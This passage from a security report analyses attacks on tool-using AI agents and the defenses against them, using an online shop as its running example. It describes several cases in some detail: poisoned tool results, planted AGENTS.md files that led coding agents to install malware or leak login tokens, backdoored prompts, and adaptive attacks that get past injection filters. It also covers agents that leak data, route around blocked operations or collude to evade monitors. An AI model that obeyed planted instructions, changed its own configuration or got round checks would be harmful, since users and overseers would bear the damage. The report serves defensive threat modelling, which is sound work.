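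Maloyan and Namiot also gave agents the same tools as direct function calls, without MCP, and the cross-server success rate fell to 19.7%. They attribute the difference to MCP's lack of isolation between servers. But an agent that calls functions directly normally collects all the results in one context too, so the shared context alone can't explain why attacks succeeded three times as often with MCP. The comparison shows that something about their MCP setup helped the attacker, but it doesn't identify what.

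### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

An agent that has read hostile text can pass it on to other agents. Many businesses give different jobs to different agents, which may delegate tasks to one another through Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a May preprint by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, describes attackers who enter through one protocol and exploit the trust between agents to reach something available only through another protocol. An attacker might start with an MCP tool and gain a second agent's privileges, or impersonate an agent over A2A to use MCP tools.

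The researcher's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Syed's *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026), breaks such an attack into steps. If the shop also had an accounts agent that issued refunds, they might look like this:

1. The translation company hides an instruction in a result that the support agent reads.
2. The support agent uses an MCP tool to look something up on an internal service.
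3. It delegates a refund to the accounts agent, which trusts requests from the support agent.
4. The accounts agent arranges the payment with an outside company under the support agent's identity.

Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that the accounts agent receives what looks like a routine request from a trusted agent and may check it less strictly than a message from outside. The accounts agent never reads the hostile translation. The attacker only needs to know that the support agent can ask for a refund, not which tools the accounts agent has.

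In October 2026, Mohiuddin published an update that drew wide attention, but its confirmed findings are narrower than this scenario. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations repaired MCP servers after Mohiuddin's reports: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five servers had allowed server-side request forgery because they sent requests to addresses supplied by the agent without checking where those addresses led. One of JPMorgan's two document-fetching tools checked addresses against an approved list, but the other fetched from any address. Google's flaw had a severity score of 8.0 out of 10 and could expose internal systems.

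These repairs support the second step, because they show that someone who steers an agent can use an MCP server to reach internal services. They don't show an instruction passing from one agent to another. The NSA warned in May that one agent's poisoned output could mislead the next, so the idea has support beyond one researcher, but how often this would work is still unknown. The June draft reports no success rates for it and describes movement between protocols as "an area for further analysis".

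### Separating servers by agent

Since the attacks depend on a shared context, the obvious remedy is to split the servers among agents with separate contexts. If the shop gave the translation server its own agent and left the other three together, the number of attacker–target pairs would fall from twelve to six. Splitting the servers evenly between two agents would leave four pairs, and giving each server its own agent would leave none.

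Agents are useful largely because they combine tools, though, and Maloyan and Namiot measured what isolation costs:

| Data flow between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding the flow prevented 86% of the successful attacks, but it also blocked about a third of the tasks that the agent had been completing, including any that read a settings file through one server and then queried a database through another. Asking the user to approve the flow prevented about half the attacks and blocked only 7% of the tasks. Asking seems better for many businesses, provided the person can see what they are approving, which the WhatsApp user couldn't.

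Maloyan and Namiot recommend user approval as the default in their proposed extension to MCP. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit the extension with the 8.7% rate, but in their table that rate is for a complete ban. It should therefore be quoted together with the 61.8% completion rate.

A simpler defense is to instruct the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. In one test, this reduced the attack success rate only from 61.3% to 47.2%, because the model still had the hostile text in its context and could follow it.

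A separate translation agent would protect the shop from shadowing and name collisions, because the support agent would never see the translation company's tool descriptions. Hostile results are harder to keep out. The support agent has to read the translated complaint to answer it, so it would also read any instruction inside the translation. The shop could limit the handover to a few fixed fields, such as an order number and a type of complaint, but then the support agent couldn't help a customer whose problem didn't fit those fields.

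Separate contexts also don't restrict what a local server's code can do. The database package could still read other agents' files on the same machine if it ran without a sandbox.

Moving the translation server to its own agent is probably worthwhile for the shop, because it isolates the one server that an outside company can change at any time. Customers who write in the shop's own language would notice no difference. Separating the database from the email server would be far more disruptive, because almost every reply the shop sends puts order details from the database into an email.

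## Cases that fit more than one category or none

An attacker's access can change during an attack. The person who compromised Cline in February 2026 started as an outsider writing the title of a GitHub issue and ended up publishing software under Cline's name, so neither "outsider" nor "supply-chain compromiser" covers the whole attack.

### From planted text to a hostile server

In October 2026, software from the security company Forever Security stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious npm package. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the instruction to install it to a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers put files with this name in a project's folder to tell coding agents how to work there, and OpenAI's agent Codex reads them when it starts. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, and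 nobody knew how it had got into the Downloads folder.

Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, showed that a web page could have put it there without a click. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, adds that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without asking, although they do show a notification. The attack that the researchers reproduced went like this:

1. A web page saves the instruction file in the Downloads folder.
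2. The user starts Codex in that folder and gives it any task.
3. Codex follows the file and adds a server called "project tools" to its own settings.
4. The command that launches this server installs the malicious package.
5. The settings apply to the whole computer, so the command runs again in later sessions, whichever folder the user opens.

Through step 3, the attacker is an outsider who has planted some text and needs somebody to start an agent in the right folder and the model to follow that text. From step 4, they are in effect the operator of a local server, and their code runs even if the model doesn't follow any further instructions. An outsider normally can't change an agent's configuration, but here Codex changed it for the attacker. That limit therefore can't be relied on when an agent can edit its own settings.

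Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that the researchers' attack on Codex succeeded in "more than 90% of attempts". Most tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. The rate is far above the 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt in Gray Swan's competition, but the two measure different things because Codex is designed to follow an AGENTS.md file in a folder the user trusts, whereas agents aren't meant to follow instructions in a web page or a support ticket. The file's 13 kilobytes of dull prose also helped, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

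The researchers wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, telling the agent to send its requests to the language model through what looked like a company gateway but was the attacker's machine. Claude complied "about 50% of the time", and each request carried the user's login token. The attacker who wrote the file thus became a network attacker, controlling the relay between the host and the model. Forever found Claude much harder to fool, but the attacks were different, so the gap between 90% and 50% doesn't measure how much harder.

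According to Forever Security, OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That argument is fair for reading the file but less convincing for the settings change that follows. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, so a product can treat changes to its own configuration differently from advice about a project. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. David could not check that figure. It is a share of customers, not of employees or sessions, so it is a poor guide to how often the attack could work.

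A supply-chain compromiser can also become an author of planted text. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) describes a demonstration by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which a hostile dependency ran during a routine build and wrote its own AGENTS.md file into the project. The attacker's code was already running on the machine, but the planted file led the agent to add the attacker's changes, in this case five-minute delays, to the developer's own program, where they could pass for the agent's normal work.

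It is more practical to record the attacker's position at each step than to choose one label for the whole attack. If the online shop considered only outsiders, it might treat a text file on a developer's laptop as harmless. If it considered only server operators, it would check the servers its developers had chosen and miss this one, which nobody chose.

### Two attackers with one goal

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced so that shopping agents can pay on a user's behalf. The user's approval takes the form of a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy and for how much. The August 2026 analysis has four threat actors:

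- A user may deny having approved a purchase.
- A merchant may overcharge, substitute goods or return tool results that mislead the shopping agent.
- A developer or operator may ship software with a backdoor, weaken its checks or steal keys.
- An external attacker is anyone else, including network attackers, supply-chain attackers and outside providers of MCP servers.

The last group is very broad, so the analysis lists capabilities separately, with fourteen kinds of access and four kinds of knowledge. It marks which of these each actor has from the start and which the actor could get only by breaking into something.

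When actors collude, Aviv and colleagues combine their capabilities and assign them their shared goal instead of adding a fifth class. If an attack requires a set of capabilities *R*, and two colluders hold the sets *A* and *B*, they can carry it out when *R* ⊆ *A* ∪ *B*, even if neither *A* nor *B* contains all of *R*.

In one of the paper's demonstrations, a user asks a shopping agent to buy one camera for at most $50 and will leave it to complete the purchase alone. Before the user signs the mandate, a second agent compares the draft with the request and must raise an alarm if the amount is too high or a restriction is missing. Then somebody releases a new prompt for this checking agent, which now accepts differences that the circumstances seem to justify. The merchant's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80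 without naming the payee. The shopping agent drafts a mandate for up to $80, payable to anyone. The checking agent raises no alarm, the user approves, and the merchant charges $80 with every signature valid.

In the paper's version the merchant may simply find that the prompt has already been loosened. But a merchant could also pay an employee of the company that provides the shopping agent to loosen it:

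| Who takes part | Result |
|---|---|
| The employee alone | The check is weaker, but an honest merchant still charges $50 |
| The merchant alone | The original rule catches the $80 limit and the missing payee |
| Both | The user gets no warning and pays $80 |

An analyst who modeled the two threats separately would rate both as minor, because the employee can't set a price and the merchant can't edit the prompt.

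Combining capabilities in this way gives the worst case, in which the colluders trust each other, share everything and act at the right moment. An employee who gets only part of a $30 overcharge on each camera would need many overcharged sales to make risking a job worthwhile. The rule also doesn't determine which combinations to examine. Six kinds of actor form fifteen pairs, and most add nothing, so it makes sense to start from an attack that no single actor can complete and ask who could supply the missing part.

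An actor may also get the missing part from a second position it holds. In another of the paper's demonstrations, a camera store's competitor runs a tool server that both stores' agents can reach. The competitor gives its quote tool a name close to the genuine one, so some requests reach it by mistake and reveal the identifiers of live transactions. It then uses those identifiers, as an ordinary caller on the shared system, to request operations reserved for the company that issues payment credentials. It needs both positions because the identifiers give it no authority by themselves and the call would be useless without them.

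### Insiders who configure the agent

Most employees have the same access as one of the six actors, depending on their job. The exception is the employee who configures the shop's agent, who writes its standing instructions, decides which servers it connects to and stores its passwords. A malicious server operator can add text to the context, but the model may not rank that text above the standing instructions. None of the six actors can write those instructions, so the shop should add an entry for this employee. The developer or operator in the payments analysis is a good template.

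Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that such a person could hide a backdoor in the system prompt, add sensitive data for somebody to extract later, or switch off logging or sandboxing to prepare another attack. A developer at the shop might instruct the agent to give any order's details to a customer who mentions a certain product code. After leaving the company, the developer could open the chat window as a customer and enter the code. Cancelling the developer's passwords would not prevent this, and a scan of the tool descriptions would not detect the backdoor.

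A business that reviews every code change but lets staff edit prompts freely could easily miss a harmful prompt edit. Aviv and colleagues recommend treating prompts, thresholds and tool permissions as versioned releases, recording where each change came from, and having the agent reject any prompt that isn't part of an approved release. They also recommend putting the rule for when to alert the user in ordinary software outside the model, so that rewording a prompt can't weaken it.

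These measures catch mistakes as well as sabotage. An honest employee who wanted fewer interruptions could have loosened the checking agent's prompt. Intent matters most after the change is discovered, because an honest employee can explain what changed and when, while a dishonest one may have deleted the logs. Errico and colleagues warn that anyone who can alter logs or suppress events can make a compromised agent look normal, which is a good reason not to let the person who configures the agent also control its records.

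### Is the agent itself an adversary?

Suppose a customer asks the shop why a parcel is late. The agent can't find out, so it emails the delivery company and attaches the customer's whole record, including unrelated old complaints. Nobody planted an instruction, and every server worked as intended.

Errico and colleagues would call this agent an "inadvertent adversary". They distinguish it from a software bug, where a program contradicts its own logic, and from a misconfiguration, which exposes abilities the operator never meant to grant. The shop meant its agent to look up customers and send email, and both calls were well formed. The harm came from how the agent combined them to finish its task. The same paper lists similar behaviour, such as revealing secrets while fixing a fault, using a powerful tool where a weaker one would do, and looking for another route when an operation is blocked.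 In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

The argument for listing the agent as a threat actor is that a security team might otherwise have no entry for harm that occurs while everything works as designed. Fixing code or settings won't remove that harm, so Errico's team recommends containing the agent's behaviour, tracing which data led to which action, and enforcing policy on each tool call.

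Aviv and colleagues, by contrast, assign intent only to people and organisations, and treat the shopping agent as part of the attack surface. If the agent behaves maliciously, they attribute this to whoever operates or has compromised it. This avoids counting both the stranger who wrote the ticket and the agent that obeyed it as adversaries in every planted-ticket attack. It also leaves responsibility with someone who can be held accountable for the damage.

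AP2's specification reportedly treats every role performed by a language model as a potential attacker. This makes sense for software that receives a bad payment request, because it can't tell whether a criminal or a confused model caused the request and has to reject it either way. An investigator, however, does need to know which one caused it.

| | Agent listed as an adversary | Agent treated as a surface |
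|---|---|---|
| First question after an incident | Why did the agent choose this action? | Who could have influenced the agent? |
| Where controls go | On the agent's own actions, even when it has read nothing hostile | On each party that can reach the agent |
| What is easy to overlook | The person who planted the instruction | Harm that nobody intended |

The second choice seems better for a list of threat actors. The shop's agent had no objective against the shop or its customer, and since the agent takes part in nearly every attack on the system, naming it does little to distinguish one attack from another. But the payments analysis doesn't handle accidents well. Each entry in its catalogue is supposed to start with the actor who initiates the threat, yet one entry describes a shopping agent that fills in a missing limit instead of asking the user, and so produces a mandate that is too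 broad. There may be no actor to name in that case. The shop could list such harm under accidents, as with Asana's leak, and apply the controls from Errico's paper there. Otherwise its staff might search the week's tickets for a planted instruction that never existed.

This answer assumes, as does the word "inadvertent", that the agent has no hostile aim of its own. A model that deliberately worked against its owner would have an objective as well as access, knowledge and capabilities, so there would be little reason to keep it off the list.

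The choice also affects what counts as collusion when a business runs several agents. Errico and colleagues describe two agents that get around controls together, one creating a distraction while the other sends data out. Aviv and colleagues describe a chain of agents that each take a valid step but end up with a mandate the user never intended. Under the payments rule, colluders need a shared goal, so the chain is a design fault unless somebody arranged it. If one attacker controls both agents in the first case, the attacker is a single actor with two sets of permissions. A monitor that checks each agent separately could miss either case, so Errico's team suggests learning what normal traffic between the agents looks like and flagging sequences that seem too well coordinated.

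## Which safeguards stop which attacker

A safeguard works only against attackers who need what it takes away. A signature proves who published a tool but doesn't show what the publisher intends. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version of the package, including the one that copied users' email. Encryption protects messages in transit, but a ticket planted by an attacker is still unsafe for the agent to read when it arrives.

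### Sandboxing local servers

In a sandbox, the online shop's database server could reach only the customer database. If the package's authors turned hostile, or somebody hijacked an update, the malicious code could no longer read the host's configuration file or other programs' passwords. It could still read every customer record, because the server needs access to them. The same limits would contain a caller who exploited a flaw in the server to run commands.

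Many developers run servers in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The Coalition for Secure AI warns against relying on containers as a strong boundary and suggests adding stricter sandboxes such as gVisor or Kata Containers. The NSA recommends using operating system controls to isolate each tool and denying each server access to files and internal networks it doesn't need.

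The coalition also recommends trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that keep a server's data from whoever runs the machine. A client can check remotely that the expected program is running there before sending it anything. These environments help against a dishonest administrator at a hosting company, but not if the expected program is itself hostile or has a flaw.

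Sandboxing the shop's local servers has no effect on attacks that work through text, including those in a remote operator's tool description or a stranger's ticket, and cross-server attacks.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit what a tool call can do, no matter who prompted it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tools with a single purpose, such as one that runs a prepared database query instead of any query the model writes. If the shop ties its order lookup to the logged-in customer's token, a customer can't open somebody else's order, even if they persuade the agent to try. Narrow permissions only partly protect against an outsider or a hostile server, since either can still misuse the access the agent has.

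Permissions can also change with each task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about tools and their arguments. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them as results come in. The researchers targeted that model with an adaptive attack, using text that presented the harmful call as a routine, already authorised step.

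| | No safeguard | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, perhaps because its milder wording also persuaded the agent less. It was therefore a weak test of Progent. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and in one of the three applications no attack worked even without a safeguard. Progent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, though they acknowledge that a stronger attack might succeed.

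### Pinning and signing

A host pins a tool by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's description and schema when the user approves it. If the server later supplies a different description, the hashes won't match and the host can ask the user to approve the tool again. This would have exposed the rug pull in the WhatsApp demonstration. The host has to make the comparison itself. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification lets clients subscribe to notices that a server's tools have changed, but the server sends those notices and a dishonest operator can leave them out.

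Pinning a description doesn't stop a remote server's operator from changing the code and leaving the description as it was. With a local server, the shop can pin the code as well. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would never have received the line of code that copied email. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning dependencies by hash instead of accepting a range of versions, and keeping a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a program. But pinning also preserves old flaws. A user who pinned mcp-remote at version 0.1.15 would have stayed vulnerable to takeover by a malicious server, so somebody has to review updates and approve the good ones.

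Signing lets users check whether an update comes from its usual publisher. It stops an attacker who tampers with a package but lacks the publisher's key. Combined with a list of approved publishers, it also stops lookalike packages. It did not stop the October attack on LiteLLM, because the attacker got LiteLLM's own release system to sign the malware.

Stanley, in *MCP security isn't inevitable*, describes Microsoft's plans for a Windows registry of MCP servers, which would combine signed code, declared privileges, security testing and a ban on silent changes to tool definitions. Signatures would also let Microsoft revoke its trust in a publisher, which limits the damage a dishonest publisher can do, but only after someone has caught them.

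### Human approval

A person who reads each tool call before it runs can catch a strange recipient or an unexpected lookup, whether a ticket, a tool description or another server's result prompted the call. Approval does not stop code that runs inside a server, or an attacker who calls an exposed server directly, because neither goes through the host's approval dialog.

Approval also depends on the reviewer's attention. If the shop's agent sends 400 emails a day, an employee who spends ten seconds on each would need more than an hour a day to review them, and almost all would be harmless. Approval fatigue is likely, and an attacker can make it worse by flooding the employee with requests. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that frequent prompts also give attackers a chance to deceive the person answering them.

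Many hosts let users turn off confirmation. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests locking that setting so ordinary employees can't change it, or having the server request confirmation itself. The server's request helps when the server is trustworthy and the agent misbehaves, but a malicious server won't ask for confirmation.

Asking for approval less often may work better. The Model Context Protocol post on tool annotations quotes a proposal to block, or require approval for, any action that could send data out once the session contains untrusted content. Under this rule, a developer whose agent only occasionally reads web pages would see few prompts, but the shop's staff would see one for nearly every reply because most of their agent's work starts with a stranger's message.

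### Filters that look for injected instructions

A filter checks a tool's description or result and blocks or removes text that looks like an attack. It can stop a stranger who copies a well-known injection into a ticket, but a determined attacker can keep rewriting the text until it passes.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, automated that process. Their program proposed an attack, received the filter's verdict and confidence score, and revised the wording. It succeeded over 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. They also tested Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive ones succeeded more than 95%.

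These are worst-case figures because a stranger who writes to the shop sees neither the filter's verdict nor its score, although they could practise on their own copy of a published filter. Nasr's team still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Catching more of the subtle attacks would mean blocking more honest messages, since many successful attack texts contained nothing obviously harmful.

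Newer models are harder to attack, but attackers can use newer models too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from November 2026, reports that attacks succeeded more often as the attacking model grew stronger. In one comparison on 80 of the scenarios Nasr's team had used, an existing automated attack succeeded in two and the paper's new attack in six, with a budget of 25 queries to the target model.

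### Limits on outgoing traffic

The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only listed addresses, or through data loss prevention software, which inspects messages for sensitive content. The proxy stops a compromised package from sending passwords to an unlisted address. It would have stopped the fake Postgres server on npm, for example, from sending data back to its author.

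The proxy can't stop a leak to a destination it has to allow. In the postmark-mcp case, an ordinary request to Postmark contained the extra recipient. In the GitHub demonstration, the stolen data never left GitHub. The shop's email server routinely sends mail to unfamiliar addresses, so a rule that the agent may email order details only to the address on the order would prevent more leaks than checking the destination machine. Ordinary code in the email server could enforce that rule.

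None of this affects a malicious user, who can read the answer in the chat window.

### Tracking where data came from

Instead of judging whether text looks hostile, a host can record who supplied it and restrict what it may influence. Costa's team at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES on this principle. At the shop, it would work roughly like this:

1. An employee asks the agent to deal with a ticket. The host labels the employee's request trusted and the ticket's text untrusted.
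2. The host stores the ticket's text outside the main model's context and gives the model only a name for it, such as `ticket_1`.
3. The model can pass `ticket_1` to the translation tool without reading it.
4. If the model needs to know something about the ticket, a second model with no tools reads it. That model can be limited to a fixed kind of answer, such as yes or no.
5. Before any call that could do harm, ordinary code checks the labels. It refuses the call if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make it, or if the data would reach somebody who may not see it.

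If the second model can only answer yes or no, an attacker has little room to pass instructions to the main model. Planted text could still make the second model answer wrongly, so a customer might get a misleading reply, but the attacker couldn't use that answer to tell the main model to look up an address.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in four simulated workplaces with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are averages over the four, each with equal weight, when no attack was under way:

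| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, and hiding untrusted text let the agent do some of the work the checks would otherwise have blocked. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with the same checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. But the attacks came from a fixed list, so these results don't show what an attacker who had studied FIDES could do.

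The design also trusts tool descriptions, so it doesn't stop a malicious server operator's easiest method, which is to write a hostile description. It also relies on someone assigning the labels correctly. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user can unknowingly paste hostile text into a trusted request, and that one version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

### Three kinds of safeguard against the same attacks

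*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) compares filters, permission rules and data tracking on attacks that corrupt a task instead of replacing it. In one of its 90 cases, an agent settles a buyer's complaint about a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that adds $175 for repairs. If the agent accepts this policy as real, it still does what its user asked but pays too much.

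The researchers ran the cases on MCP tool servers with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5:

| Safeguard | How it works | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT's isolator | Removes suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| ARGUS | Requires evidence for each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | Limits tools and arguments | 15.4% | 74.9% |
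| CaMeL | Takes recipients and amounts only from trusted data | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent hardly helped, because the agent needs the refund tool to settle a complaint and only the amount was wrong. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but also blocked most of the legitimate work. DRIFT's isolator offered the best compromise, but it was much better at catching instructions than false statements. Against it, attacks that told the agent what to do succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for those that misstated a fact, such as the authorised refund. The same weakness remained when the researchers rewrote the attacks to evade a separate detector. This test was only partly adaptive, because they did not optimise the attacks against the isolator itself.

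Other tests from late 2026 agree on the direction but not on the size of the effects:

- *The Devil is in the Context* reports that CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, with 27.5% of tasks completed. Two filters each cut attacks to 7.5%, but one left 40% of tasks completed and the other 90%.
- In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which tested several agents working together, average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL, and to zero when the tracking extended across agents.
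- *INFUSE* is the exception, with no clear reduction in attacks from either Progent or a CaMeL-style control. Progent also cut completed work by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptations of the two systems.

The spread suggests that results depend heavily on who writes the rules and how well the rules fit the job. For the shop, filtering all incoming text and setting strict rules for a few actions, such as refunds, would probably cost less than tracking everything. The refund rule could require the amount to come only from the order record.

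### Logging

A log can reveal an attack early and show afterwards who was responsible, but it can't stop one. The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact arguments, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends recording the prompt that led to the call. This helps after a shadowing attack, when a log of calls alone would wrongly implicate the email server. The shop should also keep a copy of the tool descriptions that were in the model's context at the time.

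The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecates the protocol's own logging feature in favor of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing requests through several programs. The protocol also documents how to carry a trace identifier with each message. With that identifier, the shop could link a customer's question to the lookup and the email that followed.

The host's log covers only what passes through the host, so it would have shown nothing wrong in the postmark-mcp case.

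### What the NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI recommend

The NSA's guidance and the coalition's paper both predate the current specification, but most of their advice doesn't depend on the version:

| Subject | NSA | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of servers | Prefer maintained projects and audit their code | Allow only servers that have passed a documented review |
| Permissions | Separate tools for public data from tools for sensitive data | Give each tool one purpose and each token the fewest permissions |
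| Signatures | Sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time | Sign server code and refuse to run unsigned code |
| Tool output | Check each tool's output before passing it on | Treat everything a server returns as untrusted |
| Upkeep | Keep an inventory, install patches and scan the network for open servers | Keep an inventory, repeat reviews and remove old servers completely |

The NSA's signed messages would help against an intermediary that decrypts traffic, because the intermediary could not alter a message without invalidating its signature. The coalition's signed code helps against tampering before installation. Neither would stop a legitimate server from delivering a malicious ticket.

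The coalition suggests using a gateway to collect logs in one place, but the NSA warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature and should be used with caution, especially with sensitive data.

### Who has to build the safeguards

The MCP specification states that hosts must obtain the user's consent before exposing data to a server. But the protocol's documentation, as quoted by the NSA, says that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." A server receives the same `tools/call` message whether the user studied the request, approved it without reading it or never saw it.

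The specification's rules on tokens and web origins are binding. Mohiuddin therefore overstates the problem in the June draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which claims that the specification contains no normative (binding) security requirements.

Critics object that this leaves the hardest work to developers. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* says the July revision moves critical responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Akamai, which sells security services, says the revision ends session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but shares Kale's concerns about handles, interactive pages and long-running tasks. The evidence so far supports the critics, since Huang and colleagues found many servers with insecure authorisation.

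The Agentic AI Foundation replies that the revision makes the work easier to centralise. Under the previous version, a company could not easily decide whether an agent could make a particular call for a particular user without reconstructing the session. Now a platform team can authorise each call separately and apply the same policy to every server. Stanley expects registries and lists of approved servers to make unsafe defaults harder to ship.

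This is a good answer for a company with a platform team, but a company with one developer will mostly get whatever protection its host application provides by default. The protocol's makers have a stronger case on consent than on changed tool descriptions, because no message format can make a person pay attention, but a standard could define a signed description and require clients to check it.

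### Safeguards against each actor

In the table, "stops" means a correctly configured safeguard blocks the actor's usual attack, and "slows" means it blocks some versions or limits the damage. The last row shows whether the shop's own logs would probably contain evidence of the attack. Encryption and login rules have a row because no other safeguard stops a network attacker.

| Safeguard | Malicious server operator | Malicious user or tenant | Outsider who plants content | Network attacker | Supply-chain compromiser | Cross-server attacker |
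|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing local servers | Slows | Slows | No effect | Slows | Slows | No effect |
| Narrow permissions | Slows | Stops | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Pinning and signing | Slows | No effect | No effect | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Approval by the shop's staff | Slows | Slows | Slows | No effect | No effect | Slows |
| Injection filters | Slows | Slows | Slows | No effect | No effect | Slows |
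| Limits on outgoing traffic | Slows | No effect | Slows | No effect | Slows | Slows |
| Tracking where data came from | Slows | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | Slows |
| Encryption and login rules | No effect | Slows | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect |
| Logging | Some evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Some evidence | Little evidence | Evidence |

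## Building a threat model from the taxonomy, with a worked example

A business with limited time and money has to decide which attacks to deal with first. A threat model is a written record of what it needs to protect, who could attack it and by what route, and which routes it has closed. For an agent that uses tools, the work goes in this order:

1. List the assets, meaning anything an attacker would want or could damage, and every credential that opens them.
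2. Draw how data flows between people, programs and stores, and mark the trust boundaries.
3. Place each actor at the boundaries it can reach.
4. Write out the paths, each from an access point to an objective.
5. Rank the paths.
6. Choose controls for the worst ones, rank again, and record the risk that remains.
7. Repeat whenever someone adds or changes a server, a tool description or the language model.

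In step 4, Aviv and colleagues describe each threat by its actor, the surface it acts on, the capability it uses and its goal. This makes gaps easy to spot. For example, "a poisoned tool description" has a surface and a capability but no actor or goal, so nobody could yet say how likely or harmful it is.

### STRIDE and the threats in *MCP-38*

STRIDE is a checklist of six things that can go wrong, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft in 1999. In *MCP-38*, Shen and colleagues assign one or more of its letters to each of their 38 threats:

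| Category | Example at the online shop | Threats in *MCP-38* |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A lookalike package poses as the database server | 9 |
| Tampering | The translation company rewrites a tool description after approval | 16 |
| Repudiation | No record proves which customer prompted a lookup | 3 |
| Information disclosure | A stranger receives a customer's address | 12 |
| Denial of service | A customer uses up the translation quota | 4 |
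| Elevation of privilege | A customer in the chat opens somebody else's order | 11 |

The counts add up to 55 because 15 threats have more than one letter.

Analysts usually apply STRIDE to a data-flow diagram. According to *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), the diagram has four kinds of element: processes (running code), data stores, external entities such as people, and the data flows that connect them. A later version added trust boundaries. Checking every element against all six STRIDE categories takes a long time, so some analysts check only the categories that each kind of element is prone to. Others examine each exchange between two elements.

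STRIDE categories are less precise than they look. *MCP-38* files prompt injection under information disclosure, which is a common effect of the attack, while *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* files it under tampering, which is the method. Comparing category totals from the two papers would therefore mean little. The second paper lists 57 threats across five components and classifies only one as repudiation. Repudiation still matters, because missing logs make every other attack harder to investigate.

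Both lists predate the July 2026 revision of MCP. Their entries on session hijacking apply to older versions, and a current threat model should also cover handle theft.

### What STRIDE misses when a model makes the decisions

*TRACE* (2026), a survey of threat-modelling methods that also proposes a new one, lists STRIDE's weaknesses: it produces too many threats on large diagrams, has no built-in way to rank them, and doesn't cover who the actor is or whether anyone authorised the action. A list of actors fills the gap about who the actor is. The authorisation gap is harder to fill for an agent, because the planted ticket at the shop passes every check on a single element.

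The harm comes from the sequence of steps, which an analysis of each component alone can miss. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports the same limit from a study of electricity-grid equipment, where STRIDE worked well on individual components but could miss threats that arise only between them. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that existing frameworks assume components follow predefined logic. An agent's next step depends on whatever text it has just read, so a diagram of its normal behaviour leaves out most of what it could do.

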